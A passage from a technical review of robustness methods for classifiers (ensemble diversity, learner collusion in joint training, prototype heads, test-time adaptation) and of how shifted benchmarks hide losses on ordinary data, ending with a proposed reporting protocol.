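The explanation based on confident, correct predictions fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet. The ordinary ImageNet ensemble gets 28.5% of the test images wrong, so more disagreement should be able to improve many predictions, but neither positive weight raised accuracy.

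Large networks lost accuracy without becoming more robust. Abe and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.1 as on CIFAR-10, which agrees with the group's 2022 finding that ensembles with lower in-distribution accuracy also tend to do worse under shift. But CIFAR-10.1 is a close copy of CIFAR-10, and the usual shortcuts presumably still work on it, so it doesn't test the main argument for diversity, which concerns shifts that make one feature fail.

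### What goes wrong in joint training

Jeffares and colleagues compared independent training (β = 0) with joint training (β = 1) on ImageNet.

| Network | Members | Independent (%) | Joint (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10 | 62.74 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11 | 68.91 | 4.2 |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62 | 60.81 | 9.8 |
| ShuffleNet V2 (half width) | 10 | 61.00 | 53.41 | 7.6 |
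| ShuffleNet V2 | 5 | 68.56 | 61.96 | 6.6 |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25 | 42.69 | 13.6 |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.43 | 57.34 | 10.1 |
| MobileViT | 3 | 61.29 | 54.69 | 6.6 |

Joint training lowered accuracy in every case, even though it minimises the ensemble's loss. Compact networks did no better than larger ones, and SqueezeNet lost the most. These results seem to conflict with the gains that Abe and colleagues found for small networks, but joint training has a further problem that mostly appears when β is close to 1.

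Jeffares and colleagues call this problem learner collusion. Suppose the correct answer to a regression problem is 10 and two members both predict 11. The members' average squared error is 1 and the diversity is 0. If one member adds 5 to its prediction and the other subtracts 5, they predict 16 and 6. Their average is still 11, so the ensemble's error is unchanged. The members' squared errors are now 36 and 16, which average 26, and the diversity is 25.

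The training loss for the second pair is 26 − 25β, compared with 1 for the first. At β = 0.9 it is 3.5, so training still favours the first pair. At β = 1 both pairs have a loss of 1, so training favours neither. At β = 1.1 the second pair's loss is −1.5, and moving the members' predictions further apart lowers it without limit. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the objective also has no lower bound when β is greater than 1 for a broad class of losses, including the log loss used in classification.

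They looked for this behaviour in ensembles trained on four tabular regression datasets. Diversity stayed low for most values of β and then rose steeply near 1. Subtracting each member's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, typically removed about half of the diversity in jointly trained ensembles. Dropping some members at random also increased the error much more in these ensembles, as expected if the members' errors had been cancelling one another.

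Errors that cancel on the training data may not cancel on new data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, classifiers trained jointly had a considerably larger gap between test and training loss than classifiers trained independently.

The two sets of ImageNet results are reasonably consistent. A weight of 0.9 lowered the accuracy of three ResNet-18s by 1.3 points, and a weight of 1 lowered that of five by 5.4 points. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differed; even with independent training, the five networks scored 68.1%, while the other team's three scored 71.5%. Jeffares and colleagues think that partial joint training may still be worth pursuing. A moderate weight seems to avoid the worst losses, but the ImageNet results don't show it improving on ordinary training.

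### Diversity without weaker members

Members can also differ because they have different designs, without being trained to disagree. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles from 31 CIFAR-10 designs and 92 ImageNet designs, each combining four networks that performed about equally well. For a given average member loss, these mixed ensembles generally had a slightly lower loss than ensembles of four networks of one design.

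Choosing ensemble members for variety can make the ensemble less accurate than it could have been. The most accurate networks tend to make very similar predictions, so choosing for variety often means choosing weaker networks. In one study, ensembles of the best networks did much better than the most varied ensembles. Someone with a collection of trained networks should therefore choose members mainly for accuracy and use variety to decide between networks that are about equally good.

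Another option is D-BAT, an earlier method described by To and colleagues, which trains members to agree on the original distribution and disagree on out-of-distribution inputs. This avoids encouraging disagreement on familiar images, but it requires examples from another distribution. In their review of earlier diversity methods, Abe and colleagues found significant gains only for small networks or when researchers used additional data.

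### Diverse classifiers on fixed features

Diverse Prototypical Ensembles (DPE), a method from To and colleagues, introduces diversity later, after one network has been trained in the ordinary way. The team freezes everything in that network except the final classifier, which they replace with an ensemble of 15 small classifiers called heads. Each head has one prototype per class, a point in the network's feature space, and gives the highest probability to the class whose prototype is nearest to the input's features.

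The team trains the heads one after another, each on a different random sample of the validation data with equal numbers from every class. A penalty pushes each new prototype towards a right angle with the earlier prototypes for the same class. If subgroups, such as dogs photographed indoors, are labelled, the team balances the samples by subgroup instead of by class.

The paper's example of robustness without a loss of accuracy comes from MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs taken in different settings. The paper reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.6% and average accuracy from 93.2% to 93.8%, but these gains appear to come from different runs. The 83.6% is for training without subgroup labels. The paper's full results list the 93.8% under training with subgroup labels, where worst-group accuracy was 91.7%. The test set has only 874 images, so the 0.6-point gain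 in average accuracy means about five more images were classified correctly.

The table below gives percent accuracy before and after adding DPE, using subgroup labels. MultiNLI is the sentence-pair task also known as MNLI, and CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Worst group: before | Worst group: after | Average: before | Average: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9 | 94.1 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
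| CelebA | 66.5 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 91.9 |
| CivilComments | 69.4 | 70.8 | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.5 | 75.3 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| MetaShift | 80.0 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| CheXpert | 75.6 | 76.0 | 79.4 | 79.0 |

Average accuracy fell on four of the six datasets, by 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the paper's claim that robustness doesn't reduce general performance is too strong. The gain on Waterbirds isn't a gain in in-distribution accuracy, because the standard test set, unlike the training set, shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water.

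Diversity may not be the main cause of these losses. Deep feature reweighting, an earlier method, also retrains the final classifier on balanced data but has no diversity penalty. With a less thoroughly trained network, reweighting lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.0% to 91.2%, and DPE lowered it to 89.8%. On CivilComments, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.3% with reweighting and to 82.2% with DPE. Training on balanced groups probably explains most of the loss in both methods, because it gives common groups less influence.

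Diversity may not explain most of the robustness gain either. On four datasets, going from one prototype per class to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.7% of its starting value, whereas the full method raised it by more than 20% on Waterbirds and CelebA. But combining the diversity penalty with random subsets gave higher worst-group accuracy than random subsets alone.

Making the heads diverse probably lowers accuracy less than making whole networks diverse. The network that computes the features is frozen, so the diversity penalty can't damage them. The penalty also applies to the prototypes rather than the predictions, so heads can satisfy it and still make the same predictions.

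Suppose the feature space has two dimensions. The first head's "cat" prototype is at (1, 0) and its "dog" prototype is at (−1, 0), while the second head's are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two "cat" prototypes are at right angles, so the penalty is zero. A picture with features (1, 1) is equally close to both "cat" prototypes, and both heads confidently classify it as a cat. They disagree only when the features conflict, as in a picture at (1, −1). A penalty on the predictions would also discourage agreement on the first picture.

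The shared features also limit what the heads can correct. If the network never learned to represent a camel's hump, no arrangement of prototypes will recover it. A proper test of this explanation would apply the same penalty to heads and to whole networks on the same data.

### Changing the members' weights in the average

An ensemble can also use the differences its members already have. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, leave eight language models unchanged and choose only how much each one counts in the average. Their method looks for weights with the smallest κ that satisfies

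error under shift ≤ τ + κ × size of shift

for every possible change in class proportions. Error here is the Brier score, and τ is the level of error the user will accept on ordinary data. A higher τ allows a smaller κ, which means that performance deteriorates more slowly as the shift grows.

In the paper, the robust weights lowered accuracy on unshifted data but raised it under severe shifts. On SST-5, where the task is to rate film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, the robust weights scored 48.0% without a shift. Weights chosen only to minimise average training loss scored 52.9%, and equal weights scored 52.1%. When all the test reviews came from the hardest class, the robust weights scored 36.3% and the average-loss weights 28.3%. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, the robust weights lost 0.9 points without a shift (77.6% against 78.5%)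 and gained 4.9 points under the most severe shift (72.0% against 67.1%).

By the break-even formula from the first section, the robust weights are more accurate overall than the ordinary weights once the hardest class replaces about 38% of the ordinary test data on SST-5, or about 16% on TREC. The intermediate SST-5 results fit this threshold, since the ordinary weights were more accurate at 31% and the robust weights were more accurate at 45%.

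The size of the accuracy loss depends partly on how high τ is set. Cetinkaya and colleagues set it close to the highest workable value to get the most protection against severe shifts. In their tests, lower values gave better accuracy on unshifted SST-5 reviews but less protection under severe shift.

Robust weights can raise overall accuracy. On CivilComments, they raised it from 70.1% to 72.1% and worst-group accuracy from 56.8% to 59.7%. Part of this gain may come from the choice of loss rather than from robustness, because the ordinary weights minimised log loss while the robust ones used the Brier score.

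## How do shifted benchmarks hide these costs, and which evaluations reveal them?

A benchmark made only of shifted images can't measure how much accuracy a method loses on ordinary ones. Its average score can also rise while accuracy on mildly shifted images falls, because the gains on badly corrupted images are much larger. Conversely, testing only on ordinary data can favour a model that fails when the data shift. A useful evaluation therefore includes both kinds of data and reports the results separately.

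### What mean corruption error leaves out

Hendrycks and Dietterich define a network's corruption error (CE) on one type of corruption as

CE = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are its error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are those of AlexNet. Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 types. Errors on clean images don't enter the formula. Hendrycks and Dietterich list them in a separate column, which shows, for example, a clean error of 23.9% for a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7. Anyone who quotes only the mCE leaves that information out.

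Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others, but not for severity, because the formula adds up the error rates at all five severities before dividing. Suppose a network's error rates on one corruption are 10, 15, 20, 35 and 50%, from mildest to most severe, and a method changes them to 12, 16, 19, 28 and 35%. If AlexNet's five error rates add up to 250, CE improves from 52 to 44, even though the method made the network worse at the two mildest severities.

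A second score, relative mCE, replaces each error rate in the formula with its increase over the clean error, so a method can improve its score by doing worse on clean images. In the example, suppose a different method raises the clean error from 5% to 9% and leaves the corrupted errors at their original values. If AlexNet's clean error is 30%, relative CE improves from 105 to 85. By this measure, AlexNet scored as more robust than the ResNets, although it made far more mistakes on both clean and corrupted images.

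### Favourable test conditions

Most tests of test-time adaptation also use conditions that suit the methods. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes the usual "mild" setting, in which every image in a batch has the same type of shift and the classes arrive in random order. The "wild" settings, which have uneven classes, single-image batches or mixed shifts, are harder, but on ImageNet-C they still contain only corrupted images.

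*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods. Its corruption tests used only the highest severity and mostly batches of 64. Each method's settings were chosen on Gaussian noise, which is also one of the 15 corruptions in the final score. The main results table gives accuracy averaged over the corruptions and has no column for clean images.

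Each of these choices can make a method look better than it would be in use. Schneider and colleagues found that mixing corruptions in a batch removed nearly all the benefit of batch-normalisation (BN) adaptation, and Vianna and colleagues found that unusual class mixes caused large losses. Batch size also affected a version of BN adaptation that blends test and training statistics, tested by Yu and colleagues. On ImageNet-C, it scored 33.7% with batches of 64 but only 24.1% on single images, compared with 18.2% for the source model.

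Tuning settings on severely noisy images favours large updates, because the source model has so much accuracy to gain there. In Marsden and colleagues' experiment with TENT, a higher learning rate improved accuracy on the corruption used for adaptation but reduced accuracy on clean images by more than twice as much. Researchers who tune only on corrupted images would not see this loss.

The usual tests also supply each new batch only after the method has finished adapting. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* instead streams data at a constant speed, so a slow method has to skip some updates. TENT's average error on ImageNet-C rose from 57.3% to 61.6% because it could adapt to only about a third of the batches. SAR's error rose from 56.2% to 63.4%. Methods that only recompute BN statistics were fast enough that their error did not rise.

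Unfamiliar objects can cause a larger problem. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) mixes corrupted ImageNet images with an equal number of corrupted images from classes the network never learned. The source model, a vision transformer, classified 49.8% of the familiar images correctly. EATA scored 59.5% when all the images came from familiar classes and the corruptions changed in a structured sequence, but averaged 45.5% when unfamiliar images were present.

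Results varied widely around that average. EATA still beat the source model on four of the six collections of unfamiliar images, but its accuracy fell to 39.9% on wildlife photographs and 17.7% on pictures of textures. A benchmark limited to familiar classes would have shown only the gain.

The best method on corruptions may not be the best elsewhere. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that methods that update normalisation layers were much stronger on corruptions than on natural shifts or fine-grained classes, while many methods that did well on those two ranked in the middle on corruptions.

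### Results for 75 separate conditions

Guha Majumdar and Saha compared each method with the source model in each of the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, not just on average. They used one WideResNet-28-10, a wide residual network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, with batches of 200. Every method started each condition from a fresh copy of the network.

BN adaptation raised accuracy by an average of 12.17 points, TENT by 13.29 and EATA by 12.25. The 95% confidence intervals, which reflect variation among the conditions, have lower bounds of about 9 or 10 points and upper bounds of about 15 or 16. The gains from BN adaptation averaged 25.9 points on noise, 14.4 on blur, 7.3 on digital corruptions and 4.6 on weather.

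Harm rate is the share of conditions in which a method scores below the source model. It was 9.3% for BN adaptation and EATA (seven conditions each) and 8.0% for TENT (six). The table below gives the results by severity, with gains in percentage points. The last two columns count the corruptions, out of 15, on which each method lowered accuracy.

| Severity | Source accuracy (%) | Gain: BN adaptation | Gain: TENT | Losses: BN adaptation | Losses: TENT |
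|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 3.47 | 3.97 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 6.99 | 7.78 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 11.58 | 12.63 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 15.74 | 17.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 23.07 | 24.93 | 0 | 0 |

All three methods lowered accuracy on brightness at severities 1 to 3 and on the mildest fog, contrast and defocus blur. BN adaptation and EATA also lowered it on fog at severity 2. The source model was already at least 90% accurate in these conditions.

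The harm rate therefore depends heavily on which severities a benchmark includes. For all three methods, it is 27% at severity 1 and zero at severity 5. Yu and colleagues appear to have tested the same network, since theirs also has a source accuracy of 56.49% at severity 5. They reported that BN adaptation raised accuracy by 22.55 points, almost twice the average gain over all severities, but they tested none of the conditions in which Guha Majumdar and Saha found a loss.

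At the mildest brightness setting, the losses were 0.79 points for BN adaptation, 1.14 for TENT and 0.89 for EATA. These losses are small but probably not due to chance. The smallest loss, 0.79 points, is 79 images out of 10,000. Even if the adapted and source models differed in correctness on 500 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 22 images.

TENT lost the most here, presumably because its entropy updates changed predictions that were already good. But in TTAB, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, TENT lost slightly less than BN adaptation on CIFAR-10.1, so entropy updates don't always cause extra harm.

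Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that the ranking of the three methods isn't established, because the confidence intervals overlap. But the methods were tested under the same conditions, so a paired comparison is more informative. TENT led EATA by 1.04 points on average, and the average absolute difference was 1.08. Because these figures are so close, TENT must have led in nearly every condition or trailed only by tiny amounts where it didn't.

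The EATA results probably say little about EATA in general. Its accuracy differed from that of BN adaptation by only 0.09 points on average, which the paper attributes to its filter for unreliable images. A more likely cause is the filter for redundant images. It skipped any image whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average. If that average is spread evenly over K classes, the similarity is

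1 / (√K × |p|),

where |p| is the length of the vector of predicted probabilities and is at most 1. With ten classes, the similarity is therefore at least 0.32. After the first batch, the filter would reject nearly every image, leaving EATA with almost no weight updates. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, so the same threshold could work on ImageNet.

The study never measured accuracy on uncorrupted images. It used 4,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images, but only to calculate the penalty in EATA. The mildest brightness setting is the closest substitute for clean data.

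Its other tests also concentrate on conditions where adaptation helps. In a comparison of batch sizes on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, increasing the batch from 32 to 512 raised the accuracy of BN adaptation from 82.27% to 83.62%. This improvement is small compared with the total gain of about 14 points, but it is larger than the loss on mildly brightened images. Adaptation with batches of 32 might therefore well have lowered accuracy in more of the mild conditions.

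TENT did best with batches of 128 (85.06%) and slightly worse with 512 (84.77%). Larger batches give better statistics but fewer weight updates for the same number of images, which may explain the drop. In a separate run of 256 batches at the highest severity, none of the methods collapsed. The run never returned to clean images, so it doesn't measure forgetting.

With other networks and benchmarks, losses also occur under severe corruptions. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* reports that, at the highest severity in ImageNet-C, BN adaptation lowered a ResNet-50's average error from 82.0% to 68.5% but raised its error on defocus blur from 82.1% to 85.0%.

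### When a gain is worth the loss

Whether to accept a small loss on ordinary images depends on how often shifted images occur. If a share q of images is shifted, and a method gains G in accuracy on those images and loses L on the rest, average accuracy changes by qG − (1 − q)L. The method therefore raises average accuracy only if q is greater than L / (L + G), which is the break-even formula from the first section.

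The table applies the formula to BN adaptation and TENT. Because the WideResNet's loss on clean images is unknown, the table uses its loss on mildly brightened images instead. The last row combines the loss on ImageNet-V2 reported by Nado and colleagues with the average gain on ImageNet-C reported by Schneider and colleagues, who studied a different ResNet-50.

| Method and shifted images | Loss L | Gain G | Break-even share |
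|---|---|---|---|
| BN adaptation, all severities | 0.79 | 12.17 | 6% |
| BN adaptation, severity 1 only | 0.79 | 3.47 | 19% |
| BN adaptation, severity 5 only | 0.79 | 23.07 | 3% |
| TENT, all severities | 1.14 | 13.29 | 8% |
| BN adaptation, two ResNet-50s | 3.70 | 11.5 | 24% |

These thresholds are illustrations, not recommendations. Most of them assume that all the corruptions in the average are equally common in use, and the first three rows show how much corruption severity matters. The ResNet-50 figure also combines results from experiments that aren't directly comparable. Schneider and colleagues computed their statistics from 50,000 images at a time, and a user with batches that large would probably lose less than 3.7 points on ordinary images.

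If a mistake on an ordinary image is w times as harmful as one on a shifted image, L becomes wL. With w = 3, the first threshold in the table rises from 6% to 16%.

A more serious limitation is that G and L may depend on q. The formula works for BN adaptation if each batch is either entirely shifted or entirely ordinary, but mixed batches would shrink the gain and might increase the loss. Forgetting can also increase the loss with methods that update weights. In both cases, a developer needs to measure accuracy on realistic mixtures of images.

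### When in-distribution accuracy misleads

Testing only on in-distribution (ID) data can also mislead, because the model with the higher ID accuracy may do much worse on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned model beat CLIP without fine-tuning by 13 points on the ordinary ImageNet test, but was 25 points worse on artistic versions of the same classes.

Many studies have nevertheless found that models with higher ID accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Abe and colleagues found that plain ensembles follow it too. Some researchers concluded that developers could focus only on ID accuracy.

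Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) challenged this advice in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset, and retrained only the last layer of each. They used ten random seeds per network and stopped after one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher ID accuracy tended to be less accurate on images from the new hospital.

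The differences in ID accuracy were small, and the pattern was clearer for some networks than for others. It was much clearer when the team trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Among these classifiers, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy increased further.

Teney and colleagues also showed how a study could miss the inverse pattern. When they plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, combining those from all ten networks, the pattern disappeared. These classifiers had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier reported the same kind of result and found no trade-off. Discarding every model with less than the best ID accuracy causes the same problem, because those models could reveal a trade-off.

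A small example shows how a trade-off can arise. Suppose a model has to predict a number y with mean 0 and variance 1, from a feature x = y + noise. In the training data, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the best linear prediction is 0.8x. Its mean squared error is

0.2² + 0.8² × 0.5² = 0.20,

compared with 1 for always predicting zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in the new data, the error of the same rule is

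0.2² + 0.8² × 2² = 2.60.

Using the feature cuts the error by four-fifths on ID data but more than doubles it on OOD data. This can happen when the relation between x and y becomes much less reliable, even if it doesn't reverse.

The team found inverse patterns to varying degrees in four of five other datasets. The trade-off was clear when models sorted research abstracts from a later period by subject. It was also clear on Waterbirds, but that dataset's creators reversed the backgrounds on purpose, so this result is weaker evidence of how common the problem is. On yearbook portraits, the trade-off was small and appeared only among the best models. When models predicted whether patients would return to hospital, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together.

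The Camelyon17 result may depend partly on batch normalisation. Seligmann and colleagues found that recomputing the batch normalisation statistics removed much of that dataset's difficulty, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with networks adapted this way.

Later work has mostly supported the warning and looked for its causes. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that wrong training labels can make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. On coloured handwritten digits, the two rose together when few labels were wrong but moved in opposite directions when many were. Stopping training before the network had fitted the wrong labels restored the positive relation.

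Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that models relying on a shortcut often do well on these benchmarks because the shortcut still works on the shifted test set. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal this reliance, and show that ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. Most of the popular benchmarks they checked do have one, so these benchmarks may be poor tests of whether a method removes shortcuts.

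Accuracy on a whole test set can also follow the line when accuracy on a large part of it doesn't. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. They then searched for a subset of examples on which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, and checked the result on models they hadn't used to select the subset.

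The table gives the largest groups with an inverse relation, which the team defined as a correlation below −0.3 between ID and OOD accuracy. VLCS contains object photographs from four collections, Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and the OOD part of PACS consists of sketches.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest group with an inverse relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
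| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was +0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 in the selected group. The signs can differ because a large improvement on a few images can outweigh a small decline on many. If a model with better ID accuracy is one point worse on 77% of the X-rays and ten points better on the other 23%, it is about 1.5 points better overall.

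The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the selected images weren't simply the hardest ones. Some groups also had recognisable features, such as the partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures among the selected wildlife photographs.

However, the search looked specifically for images that would produce an inverse relation, and a hospital or nature reserve may never encounter only those images. The result shows that these failures exist within standard test sets, but not how often they would matter in use. It also limits what Abe and colleagues' result implies. Their ensembles followed the line on whole test sets, but higher ID accuracy could still come with lower OOD accuracy on some groups of images within those sets.

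### A reporting protocol

A study of a robustness method could reveal most of these costs by reporting the following:

1. **Clean accuracy with and without the method.** Both versions should classify the same original test images. For an ensemble, the study should report four results: one network and the full ensemble, each with and without the method. It should also count the images that only one version got right, which shows whether a small difference could be chance.
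2. **Accuracy at every severity.** Clean images can serve as severity zero, in the same table as the other five. An average can follow, but shouldn't replace these figures.
3. **Several batch sizes and class mixes.** Batches of 1, 16, 64 and 500 would cover most uses. The clean images need the same tests as the corrupted ones, including some with batches dominated by a few classes.
4. **Mixed streams.** The share of shifted images could be 0, 5, 25, 50 and 100%, first in separate batches and then mixed within batches. The results would show the break-even share directly, without assuming that gains and losses stay constant.
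5. **Harm rate and the size of the losses.** A harm rate of 8% could mean six trivial losses or six disasters, so a study should also name the conditions and give the largest loss. Where a shortcut could fail, it should report accuracy on the worst-performing group too.
6. **Accuracy after a return to clean data.** The method should adapt to corrupted images and then classify clean ones without a reset. Comparing this with a fresh copy that adapts only to clean images separates forgetting from the immediate cost of adaptation.

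Researchers should choose all the settings before these tests, using separate data that include unshifted images. Otherwise, they could choose a different learning rate for each test and report a combination of results that no single system could achieve.

The full protocol takes many more runs than a standard benchmark, but the most important addition, testing on clean images, takes little compute. CIFAR-10-C already requires classifying 750,000 corrupted images, so adding the 10,000 clean ones increases the work by 1.3%.
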